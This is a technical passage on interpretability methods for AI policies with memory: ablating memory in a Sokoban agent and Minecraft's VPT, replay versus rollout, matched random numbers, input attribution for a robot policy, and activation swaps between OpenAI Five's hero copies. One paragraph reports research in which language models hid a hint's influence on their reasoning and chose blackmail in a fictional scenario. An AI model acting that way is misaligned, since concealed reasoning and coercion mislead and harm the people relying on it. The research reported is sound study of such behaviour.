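These drops would lower the 76.6% solve rate in the 2024 study to about 32%, 69% and 45%. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same number of channels, and the drop is about four times as large for the path channels. The other 37 channels also had some effect, so the path channels are not the only store.

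The results show how much DRC relies on its memory, which may be more than the game requires. By this estimate, DRC without long-term storage in its path channels does much worse than the residual network, which never had a memory. The residual network learned to work out everything from one observation, while DRC learned to build on what it had computed at earlier timesteps.

An analyst also has to find out which part of the state carries the memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues took an LSTM's cell state, which is supposed to be the long-term store, and replaced it with its average at the start of every timestep, the solve rate fell by only 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Some of that damage may come from feeding the network an unnatural average, but swapping only the cell state would still miss much of what this network remembers.

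Finally, they tried to change the agent's next action by editing the channels at 10,000 timesteps. The score is the share of those timesteps at which they could make the agent take some other action. The last two rows give the corresponding scores for the 2024 probes.

| What they edited | Score |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
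| Box and agent paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about memory, because those channels hold the decision just before the output. The score for box paths is more informative because these channels also represent pushes many steps ahead. Agent paths score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. All the scores are generous, because a test counts as a success if any one alternative works. By this measure, edits made with the 2024 box probe score 82.5%, but they produced a specified direction only 49.3% of the time.

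Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Probe accuracy can also be a misleading guide to which layer to edit. In a DRC with nine layers and one pass per timestep, Bush and colleagues found that probes for box moves were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits worked much better at layer 6.

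The main analysis covers a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and connecting weights in four others trained from different random seeds.

### Lining up two runs

Swapping memory at the same timestep number works well only if the same things have happened in both runs by then. Suppose the toy policy sees an enemy on the left at timestep 1 in one run and on the right at timestep 3 in another. The table shows m after each timestep.

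| Timestep | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy on the left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

If the analyst swaps the second run's memory from timestep 3 into the first run, left minus right at timestep 4 changes from 0.5 to −2. Part of this change comes from which side the enemy was on, and part from how recently it appeared. The second run's memory from timestep 5 is a better match because, like the memory it replaces, it comes two steps after the enemy appeared. Swapping it in gives −0.5, and the two memories differ only in which side the enemy was on.

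In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues aligned recordings in this way to study squares that two boxes cross in different directions. They set the first push to time zero and averaged the activations around it. Short-term path channels mainly represent pushes in the next ten or so steps, while long-term channels represent later pushes. Before the first push, a long-term channel already represented the second direction, but the short-term channel for that direction stayed inactive until the first push was over. In the case they traced, the short-term channel for the first direction had been suppressing the one for the second through a gate. Averaging by timestep number would have blurred this switch, because the pushes happen at different times in different levels.

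Aligning runs by an event can introduce another mismatch, since one run may be much further into its episode than the other. For example, the DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box. Most of these detours begin in the first five steps, when plans improve quickly anyway. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compared each step of a detour with a step at the same timestep in another episode. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during detours and 0.60 otherwise. This suggests that the agent uses the detours to gain time for planning.

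They also replaced detours with the same number of forced pauses. After either the detour or the pauses, the agent is on the same square of the same board and has made the same number of passes through the network, but its memory was built from different observations. This is close to swapping memory between perfectly aligned runs. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path in both cases for at least 30 steps, so the extra passes seem to matter more than what it observes during the detour. Pauses could also delay one run until its key event lines up with another's, but they affect more than timing because the network continues to improve its plan while it waits.

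Sokoban runs also have to share the same level layout, because the memory stores routes by square and a state from a different level could contain routes that pass through walls. With a frame cache, the analyst should replace each frame with one of the same age, because attention can depend on age. One attention head in VPT mostly attends to every fourth frame, and it kept doing so when Jucys and colleagues showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times.

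### VPT's frame memory

VPT needs three to ten minutes, or 3,600 to 12,000 frames, to make a diamond pickaxe, but its transformer can attend to only the last 128 frames. To see how it keeps track of the task, Jucys and colleagues plotted the strongest attention that any of its 64 heads gave to each past frame. The last three or four frames always received attention, and so did a few older key frames, such as the moment a block breaks or the message that appears after the agent makes a stone pickaxe. They suggest that the key frames mark the agent's stage in the task, but call this speculative.

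Jucys and colleagues' simplest intervention was to reset the memory at every timestep. The agent could barely reach a tree, chopped one log with difficulty and never crafted anything. They conclude that memory matters to VPT even when a single frame is enough to infer the next action. But the reset also creates an unusual combination of a frame from the middle of a game and the memory of an agent that has just started. As with DRC, failure after a reset shows that this network relies on its memory, but a policy trained without memory might do better.

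They also changed individual frames. In one test, they showed the inventory screen for a single frame at timestep 50 and left the rest of the recording unchanged. One head in the first layer then attended mainly to that frame for as long as it stayed in the window. After it left, the action probabilities still differed slightly, by around 0.1%. This is possible because later frames store information from earlier ones. With four layers, information could in principle carry over from about 500 frames back.

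Jucys and colleagues also replaced 128 frames with solid red, starting at frame 150, which in effect wiped the memory. When the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking was back near 100% within a few frames, but the less certain camera probabilities took much longer to recover. They suggest that the agent may not have needed its memory to choose to attack, since it was facing a tree, or that uncertain actions may simply be easier to disturb. Comparing log-odds for both action components would help settle this, because the near-certain attack probability may hide a slower recovery. Swapping in the cache from another ordinary run would be a cleaner test, because it would remove the same history without filling the memory with frames that no game produces.

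None of these tests shows whether the key frames mark the agent's stage in the task. To find out, an analyst could replace the cached entries for the frame showing the stone-pickaxe message with those from an uneventful frame of the same age. The cached entries for later frames may already contain the information, so a second version of the test should replace the picture itself and rerun the model from that frame onward. Replay has no sampling noise, so any difference would come from the swap. If the probability of going on to look for iron fell only in the second version, the agent would be relying on copies of the message in later frames' entries.

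## Effects that return through the environment

Replaying a recording makes VPT's action probabilities repeatable, but the agent's actions then don't affect what it observes next. In ordinary play, a patch at one timestep can affect later actions both by changing the memory state that the network carries forward and by changing the current action, which alters the world and therefore the next observation.

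### Replay and rollout

In open-loop replay, the analyst feeds the patched network a recorded sequence of observations, regardless of the actions it outputs. The patch can't change these observations, so any later difference from the unpatched run must have come through memory. In a closed-loop rollout, the environment carries out the patched agent's actions and the network receives the resulting observations, so the patch can affect later behavior through both memory and the environment. If the agent also takes its previous action as an input, replay isolates the memory state only when the analyst supplies the recorded action instead of the new one.

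When a language model's output token is changed, the new token also becomes part of the model's later input. An analyst can keep the original text in place or let the model continue from the change. The analyst fully controls this text, whereas an agent's next frame usually has to come from a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this control to separate the routes in a language model. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual, so the text itself carried the hint's influence. The equivalent for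 an agent is to restore the original memory but leave the changed world in place.

### A position and a memory

A small example shows how the two routes can hide each other. Let x be an agent's position, a its action and m its memory:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)

a(t) = −0.5x(t) + m(t)

m(t+1) = 0.5m(t)

The agent steers back towards zero, and anything in its memory halves at each timestep. Everything starts at zero, so the unpatched agent never moves. The patch adds 1 to m(0).

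| Timestep | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (both runs) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Action in replay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Position in rollout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Action in rollout | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In replay, the recorded position is always zero, so the action equals the memory. In the rollout, the first action moves the agent to 1. At timestep 1, the new position contributes −0.5 to the action and the memory contributes +0.5, so the agent acts exactly as it would have without the patch. An analyst who saw only that action would think the patch had worn off, although half of it is still in memory. At timestep 2, the patch's effect in the replay is in the opposite direction from its effect in the rollout.

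In a second replay, the analyst isolates the other route by feeding the rollout's positions to an unpatched agent. The agent's memory stays at zero, and its actions are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.375. Adding these to the actions in the first replay gives the rollout's actions exactly, because this policy adds position and memory together. In a network that combines them nonlinearly, the actions from the two replays may not sum to the rollout's actions.

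The exact zero at timestep 1 depends on the numbers chosen, but some cancellation is likely in any policy that corrects its own errors. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studied this in control systems, such as thermostats, which hold a quantity steady despite outside disturbances. In one simulation, the correlation between the disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999, while the correlation between the sensed quantity and the output was 0.002, even though the disturbance could affect the output only through the sensed quantity. A lack of correlation between two variables in a feedback loop is therefore poor evidence that one doesn't affect the other.

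If the analyst cares about the final outcome rather than a particular action, a different split may be more useful. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) divides the effect of changing one action into the part that passes through later actions and the part that passes through the state of the environment. In a simulated sepsis case, treatment failed, but changing one action would have given it an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect came through the later actions of the clinician and an AI assistant, and 54% came through the patient's changed condition.

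The second part can be measured by changing the first action and holding all later actions fixed, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the two parts then don't always add up to the total. They get an exact split by keeping the later actions from the changed run and undoing only the first action's effect on the state.

### Which question each procedure answers

| Procedure | Question |
|---|---|
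| Patch, then read the action at the same timestep | Does this activation affect the current choice? |
| Patch once, then replay the recording | Does memory carry the effect to later choices? |
| Patch once, then roll out | What does the agent end up doing differently? |
| Replay the patched rollout's observations to an unpatched agent | How much would the changed world alter the actions by itself? |
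| Patch at every timestep of a rollout | What does the agent do while the activation stays overwritten? |

*STAGE* (2026) includes a test of the first kind. It copied activations at layer 16 of OpenVLA, a robot policy, between 100 pairs of examples with different targets. The patched action moved towards the other example's action in only 37% of cases, and its average distance from that action rose from 1.290 to 1.344. This is evidence of a weak effect on one action, but it doesn't show where the robot's hand would end up, because over a rollout a small, consistent push can build up and the policy can correct a large one. The solve rates of Sokoban agents with ablated memory, by contrast, came from rollouts, so they already include any recovery.

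Grant and colleagues used the last procedure on robot policies, recording activations during one task and writing them into every timestep of a rollout of another. The actions of one policy, π0.5, followed the recorded task instead of the new one 99.6% of the time. When they moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded place, a real arm still went to the old place in all 50 trials. They conclude that the activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates rather than towards an object.

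The procedure makes this result hard to avoid. Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17, apparently the last two of 18 in the module that produces the actions, at every action position. Very little computation follows those layers, and on the real arm they also reused the recorded sampling noise. This is close to playing back the recorded actions, so the policy could hardly respond to the object's new position. Overwriting an earlier layer, or stopping after a few timesteps, would better test what the activations encode.

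### Histories the agent would not have produced

The main objection to replay is that it puts the agent in histories its own actions would not have produced. At timestep 1 of the toy replay, the agent has just taken an action of 1 but its position is still 0, which can't happen in a real episode. If a patch makes VPT turn left, the next recorded frame shows a view that hasn't turned. A network with memory may respond to that mismatch as well as to the patch.

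Experiments on language models suggest that an unnatural history can make an influence look weaker than it is. Macar and colleagues tried to steer models away from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from another run had little effect on the final decision, and the models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and some of these sentences eliminated the blackmail altogether.

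An analyst could do something similar with an agent by running many rollouts from one saved state and grouping them by the action the agent sampled. The agent would then have produced every history itself. However, this measures the effect of the action, not of any particular activation.

The objection doesn't apply to every timestep of a replay. Replay and rollout are identical until the patched agent first samples an action that differs from the recorded one, provided the environment's random events are the same. An analyst can find that timestep and treat the results after it with more caution.

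Replay can also miss effects that the environment amplifies. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes a known problem: driving policies trained on data in which stopped cars usually stay stopped may fail to start again once they stop. If a patch made such a policy brake to a halt, the car could stay stopped in a rollout, but a replay would keep showing the policy a moving road, and the effect might soon vanish.

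Most evidence on how well replay predicts rollouts comes from comparing whole policies. In *WorldToken* (2026), the error on recorded robot actions had a rank correlation of −0.980 with rollout success across 50 policies, but it did not reliably rank neighbouring training checkpoints. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop driving benchmark and one that uses rollouts, based on only eight methods. Methods that gave up progress for safety ranked high in the open-loop benchmark but did worse in rollouts, where they lost points for slow driving and timeouts. Patching one component usually changes a policy only slightly, so comparing the original and patched policies is more like comparing neighbouring checkpoints than comparing a weak policy with a strong one. The high correlations across whole policies are therefore weak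 evidence that replay predicts the effects of a patch.

### Random actions and the cost of rollouts

Another problem with rollouts is that most policies sample their actions, so the same start can lead to different behavior. Jucys and colleagues placed VPT at an equal distance from two villagers under leaves and ran about 100 rollouts from that start. The agent went for the left villager roughly half the time and the right villager roughly half the time. In several rollouts it ran past both towards some trees, and in one it turned around and went the other way.

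Each rollout took about 15 CPU minutes, so 100 would take about 25 CPU hours. Suppose an ablation raised the share going left from 50% to 60%. With 100 rollouts in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the result. Detecting the change four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes nearly 400 rollouts per condition, or about 200 CPU hours in total. Jucys and colleagues tried 8,192 ablations on every recorded frame and compared action probabilities instead of running rollouts for each one. Running 100 rollouts per ablation would have taken about 23 CPU years.

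Even with enough rollouts, averages can hide changes. If an ablation raised the chance of turning around from 1% to 3%, the shares of rollouts going left and right would barely change. (A behaviour with a 1% chance is absent from more than a third of samples of 100 rollouts.) An ablation could also send the agent left in some worlds and right in others while leaving the average at 50%. In a small maze like the one Mini and colleagues studied, an analyst can avoid sampling by multiplying the action probabilities along a path, but Minecraft has too many possible paths for this.

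Sharing random numbers between the original and patched runs reduces the noise. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the estimated effect from M pairs of runs as

(1/M) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)],

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the intervention. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides which villager the agent approaches. The original agent goes left if the number is below 0.5, and the patched agent goes left if it is below 0.6. With separate random numbers, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. With shared numbers, the covariance is 0.2 and the bracket falls to 0.09, so the analyst needs fewer than a fifth as many pairs. The pairs also show which runs changed.

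Starting both runs from the same seed doesn't guarantee that corresponding events get the same random numbers. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, so if one run uses an extra number, every later event in that run gets a different number from its counterpart. In Buffalo and colleagues' example, a simulated vaccine with no effect still changes who falls ill later, because the program draws one more number for each person vaccinated. They instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event. In simulations of births and maternal deaths, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found that matching by event produced more closely correlated pairs of runs than sharing a seed did.

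For a policy, the label could be the timestep and the action component, such as "camera, timestep 40". The benefit will shrink as the two runs diverge, because the agents will face different choices at timestep 40.

### Replacing a robot's inputs during a rollout

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) used rollouts to find out which inputs a robot policy needs, and when. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks. The policy receives images from an outside camera and a wrist camera, the robot's own state, and a written instruction, and it plans eight actions at a time. For each task, they divided one successful rollout into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed.

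Kim and Park then restarted from the same initial state and replaced chosen inputs during chosen phases with an average image, an average state or an empty instruction. The other inputs came from the environment's current state rather than the recording, so each replacement could affect everything that followed. They call these runs counterfactual trajectories.

Their measure is a Shapley value for each block, meaning one input in one phase. It averages, over random orderings of the blocks, how much the task's success rate rises when a block is left intact along with those before it. They used 128 orderings per task, with the same seed for every rollout in an ordering. A task with five phases has 20 blocks and needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 rollouts, while testing every combination of intact blocks would take more than a million.

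The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the group of tasks with different goals, for example, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's state became more important later.

To check the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks and measured how much success fell, then kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. Higher scores are better in both columns.

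| How the blocks were ranked | Replacing the top blocks | Keeping only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from rollouts | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time in rollouts | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The immediate change in the action was a useful guide to what the task required, but the Shapley values were a better one. The comparison is biased toward the Shapley values, because they are computed from the same kind of success rate that the test measures. Replacing one block at a time needs far fewer rollouts and was not clearly worse in the first test.

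Kim and Park also found that some later inputs mattered more when an earlier one was missing. Across 1,046 pairs of blocks, the later block's contribution to the success rate rose from 0.025 to 0.082. Some of this increase is due to selection, because they chose pairs that showed this pattern. When they retested 38 of the strongest pairs in new runs, the effect persisted on average but was less consistent for individual pairs.

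In pairs of this kind, the later input helped to rescue the task in 81.3% of cases, and in 62.5% of cases it did so without bringing the robot's hand back towards its original path. In the control pairs, the later input brought the hand back towards its path in 50.0% of cases but helped to rescue the task in only 18.8%. Distance from the original path is therefore a poor substitute for task success in judging whether an agent has recovered from an intervention.

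These results cover one policy in simulation, with phases taken from a single successful run per task. Kim and Park replace inputs, not activations, so their results also don't show which parts of the network use each input. The same design could test this by overwriting one attention head during one phase at a time. The compute required would depend heavily on the environment. At 15 CPU minutes per rollout, as in VPT, 2,688 rollouts would take 672 CPU hours.

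## Policies that control several agents

When a policy controls a team, its action vector contains a whole action for each agent, and each of those actions can have several components. The factorised form still applies, but the product runs over agents as well as action heads. An analyst can also swap activations between two agents at the same moment of the same game, though whether that makes sense depends on how the agents share a network.

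| Design | Can an analyst swap activations between agents? | Do directions mean the same thing for both agents? |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one vector for the whole team | No, all the heads read the same vector | Not in general, since each agent's head has its own weights |
| One network, one vector per agent | Yes, at any layer | Yes at the output, if the agents share an action head |
| Copies of one network with shared weights | Yes, at any layer | They have the same effect on later layers, but the copies may use them differently |
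| Separately trained networks | Only through a fitted map | No |

### One network for the whole team

Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained a transformer with one token per agent on a task in which three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. Each agent's token starts as

h_i = x_i + e_i + p_i,

where x_i comes from the agent's observation, e_i is a learned identity vector and p_i is a learned vector for its place in the list. One linear head reads every agent's final vector, so the direction for "left" in the last layer is the same for all of them. An analyst could copy one agent's vector into another's place at any layer, but after the first attention layer the vector also contains information about teammates.

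Thakur and Singhal changed the order in which the agents were listed, and this changed 49.8% of the agents' preferred actions. Attention depends on the agents' order only through their identity and position vectors, e and p, so reordering the list is equivalent to leaving the observations in place and swapping these vectors among the agents. A random reordering of three agents leaves any given agent in its original place a third of the time, so the rate among agents that moved was probably higher.

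Penalizing this sensitivity during training reduced the figure to 19.6%, but the share of timesteps on which all three agents preferred the same action rose from 18.7% to 73.9%. With four agents and a penalty of the same strength, reordering changed nothing, because all four agents took the same action at every timestep. That policy also had the highest return of the six four-agent policies in the study, each trained once, so an analyst looking only at returns would have missed the problem. If a swap has no effect, an analyst should check how often the agents' actions differ before concluding that identity doesn't matter.

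### Copies and separate networks

In many teams of agents, each agent runs a copy of the same network. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a single network can learn to act appropriately for each agent if its input indicates which agent it is controlling. Because the copies have the same weights, swapping activations between them is ordinary activation patching between two runs of one network.

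The copies may still represent the same situation differently. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the hidden features of three agents that receive the same observation. The features are identical when the agents have no identity label, overlap heavily when they have one, and overlap only partly when each agent uses a differently pruned version of the network. An analyst who trains a probe on one copy should therefore test it on the others before using it there.

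Separately trained networks don't share coordinates even if they behave identically, because reordering a layer's units and their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. So copying activations directly from one network to another would scramble them. An analyst could fit a map from one network's activations to the other's on matched observations and patch through it, but a failed patch might then reflect a bad map. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) groups similar agents and gives each group its own network, so direct swaps make sense only within a group.

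### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling a character called a hero. It beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer with 4,096 units. Five copies of the network, with the same weights but separate memory states, each control one hero.

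Each copy receives about 16,000 values per timestep. Almost all of these values are the same for every copy because teammates share their vision in Dota 2. The exceptions are the map near the hero, the hero's previous action, and a few features such as each unit's distance from the hero. To indicate which hero a copy controls, the network appends that hero's embedding to the processed observation before the LSTM.

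The copies are also connected by a step before the LSTM called the cross-hero pool, which compares the first quarter of each copy's vector across the five copies and keeps the largest value at each position. A patch to one copy before this step can therefore change what the other four receive. To study one copy alone, an analyst would have to hold the pooled values fixed. A patch to the memory state comes after the pool, so it can affect teammates only through later observations.

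The network chooses each hero's primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, from up to 30 options. It also outputs a delay (4 options), a target unit (189) and a position offset (81), which gives up to 1,837,080 combinations. The primary action determines which of the other outputs are used. Attacking uses the target unit and ignores the offset, while moving does the reverse. Targets are the easiest component to compare between copies because two heroes can attack the same tower, whereas the same offset from two heroes leads to two different places.

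### A proposed swap between heroes

Researchers could swap the identity signal or the memory state between copies of OpenAI Five, though no published study appears to have done so. This would avoid much of the difficulty of matching two runs, because at any timestep the five copies have played the same game for the same length of time and received nearly the same observations. Their memories differ mainly because they controlled different heroes.

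Suppose that one hero, Sniper, is attacking a tower while a teammate, Crystal Maiden, is attacking an enemy hero. The analyst transfers the identity signal, the memory state or both from Crystal Maiden's copy of the policy into Sniper's, runs one timestep and reads the target that Sniper's copy outputs. The table shows the expected result under two simple hypotheses about the memory.

| Copied into Sniper's network | Memory holds each hero's own plan | Memory holds one plan for the team |
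|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Tower | Enemy hero |
| Memory state | Enemy hero | Tower |
| Both | Enemy hero | Enemy hero |

If memory holds a team plan, the identity signal selects the hero's part in it. The last row checks the method by swapping both memory and the identity signal. Only the small differences in observation remain, so Sniper's output should be close to Crystal Maiden's. If it isn't, those differences matter more than we would expect from so few.

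The identity signal also reflects the hero's health, position and other properties, because the network computes the embedding from them. Swapping at moments when the two heroes are close together and in similar condition would reduce these other differences. Swapping only one of the two signals also creates a combination that never occurs in play. Repeating the swap when both heroes have the same target would give a rough estimate of the disruption this causes, much as same-place swaps did in the maze study.

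Existing evidence is consistent with both hypotheses. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict future events from the LSTM's hidden state, such as whether a hero would help destroy a particular building. They found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Berner and colleagues report that the predictions differ between heroes. In a few cases, the networks predicted that one or two heroes would not join an attack, and those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

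This could mean that each copy remembers its own plan, or that it remembers a plan for the whole team. The hidden state at a given timestep already includes the current identity signal, which the prediction network could combine with a team plan. Swapping the memory from the previous timestep would distinguish between the two explanations.

### How little work there is

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in this field. Poupart also wrote TDHook, and the three researchers argue for applying tools of that kind to trained networks instead of designing networks to be interpretable. They match tools to problems as follows:

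- To find agents with similar roles, compare their internal representations, or use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features.
- To decode learned messages, align the agents' representations and test the messages with interventions.
- To monitor messages in ordinary language, attribute an agent's prediction to particular words.
- To coordinate a swarm, steer activations towards cooperation or towards a better division of goals.
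- To credit individual agents, use Shapley values, or a cheaper method that passes relevance backwards through the network.

These are sensible starting points, but the paper reports no experiments, and none of its proposals involves swapping activations between agents.

There is still very little experimental work on these policies. Only two studies, from 2025 and 2026, appear to have disrupted activations inside multi-agent policies that output actions directly, and both come from the same neuroscience laboratories at UCLA. No published study appears to have applied an action lens to such a policy, traced a circuit in one, or patched hidden activations from one teammate into another.

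*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one of the UCLA studies, trained pairs of recurrent agents to act within a short time of each other. The agents learned to wait when their partner was far away. Some units represented the decision to wait and others the decision to proceed, and disrupting these units impaired cooperation. The other study, described in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, divided the activity of interacting agents into a part synchronised between them and a part unique to each. Disrupting the synchronised part substantially reduced social behaviour. Neither result shows that the agents' activations are interchangeable, because activity can vary together without using the same coordinates in both networks.

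Other studies observe the network without intervening on it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the 56 attention heads of an agent for a two-player strategy game. Attention in one head tracks where the opponent's hidden general is likely to be, but the paper doesn't establish whether the head affects the agent's actions. Gupta and colleagues plot attention between pairs of agents and actions in their team policies, but this evidence is also correlational.

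*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a language model playing strategic games and identifies the five attention heads that attend most to the opponent's past actions. Ablating all five changed the model's choice score by only 0.041, while steering along one direction in the residual stream changed it by about 0.6. Heads that attend to an opponent may therefore contribute little to the decision.

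Interventions are easier when training has given the network explicit concepts. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), agents learn to estimate facts about one another, such as orientation, and the analyst overwrites those estimates during play. The effects on reward suggested that one member of a team was attacking and another defending. But weighting the concept predictions too heavily in training made the agents' behaviour break down. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) also builds in concepts and adds a component to align them across agents.

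Rollouts are harder to interpret in a team because a patch to one agent can change what its teammates do. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about language models that play against each other, and regenerates the later play after each intervention. An analyst could separate the effect that passes through the teammates from the rest of the patch's effect by running one rollout in which the teammates react to the patched agent and another in which they repeat their recorded actions.

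### Crediting agents and crediting components

Shapley values can also be misleading across this literature, because studies use the same formula to divide very different things.

| What receives credit | What the method divides |
|---|---|
| Agents | The team's reward |
| Agents | Influence on teammates' policies |
| Observation features | One output of a policy |
| Attention heads | A difference between logits |

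The usual multi-agent version corresponds to the first row. The analyst measures the team's reward when different subsets of agents play normally and the other agents' actions are replaced, for example with random ones. Suppose one agent holds a door open while another carries out treasure worth 10, and a third does nothing useful. The first two each get a credit of 5, and the third gets 0. These credits measure each agent's contribution to the outcome, not how its network chose its actions. In OpenAI Five, all the copies have the same weights, so a difference in credit between two heroes would have to come from their abilities, situations, memories or random choices.

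*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits an agent for its influence on its teammates' policies, without using reward. This is closer to measuring how decisions depend on one another, but it still treats each agent as a single unit.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applies the same coalition idea to attention heads in GPT-2. Three heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed through their pairings with other heads. Similarly, if either of two guards in a team can protect a gate alone, removing one changes nothing, although Shapley values give each guard half the credit.

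A team of 50 agents has more than 10¹⁵ subsets, so large teams need sampling or another method. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) instead randomises agents' actions at selected moments and measures the change in reward. The method requires no access to the network's internals, so it finds important moments in a game but not the components responsible for the decisions.

### Predators and prey

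Assigning credit to individual agents doesn't explain how a group pattern forms. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated predators and prey. Predators gain a point when they touch prey, and the prey lose one. Moving carries a small penalty. The prey learn to form herds even though they get no reward for staying together.

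Each prey outputs two action components, turning and acceleration. Mi and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to attribute each component to the features of the observation. The position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on turning, while no feature had much effect on acceleration. When they fixed acceleration at its maximum, the prey still formed compact groups.

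They also retrained the policy with some input features hidden. The prey still lined up when their neighbours' orientation was hidden, but they no longer coordinated at all when relative positions were hidden. Retraining shows what information is enough to learn the behaviour, but not what the original policy used, because the new policy may have learned a different method.

Mi and colleagues built an Agent Response Map to connect individual choices to the group pattern. They placed a virtual prey, invisible to the real agents, at each point in the environment and recorded how the policy would turn there. The response changed sharply along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. The real prey also gathered near this boundary, at an average distance of about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for three standard rule-based models of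 flocking.

Mi and colleagues conclude that the agents implicitly learn this geometric structure. The gathering is well supported, but the sharp change on the map has a simpler possible explanation. The output of this kind of network changes continuously with its input, so a true jump in the output must come from a jump in the input. The observation lists predators in order of distance, and the first two entries swap exactly at the boundary. A prey that simply turned away from the nearest predator would also tend to end up at the boundary, because crossing it makes the other predator the nearest.

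The map shows how the policy acts on different inputs, not what its hidden layers represent. The policy has only three layers of 64 units, so an analyst could probe each layer for a direction that encodes distance to the boundary. They could then remove that direction and test whether the prey still gathered at the boundary. If the prey did, the policy might be relying only on the position of the nearest predator.
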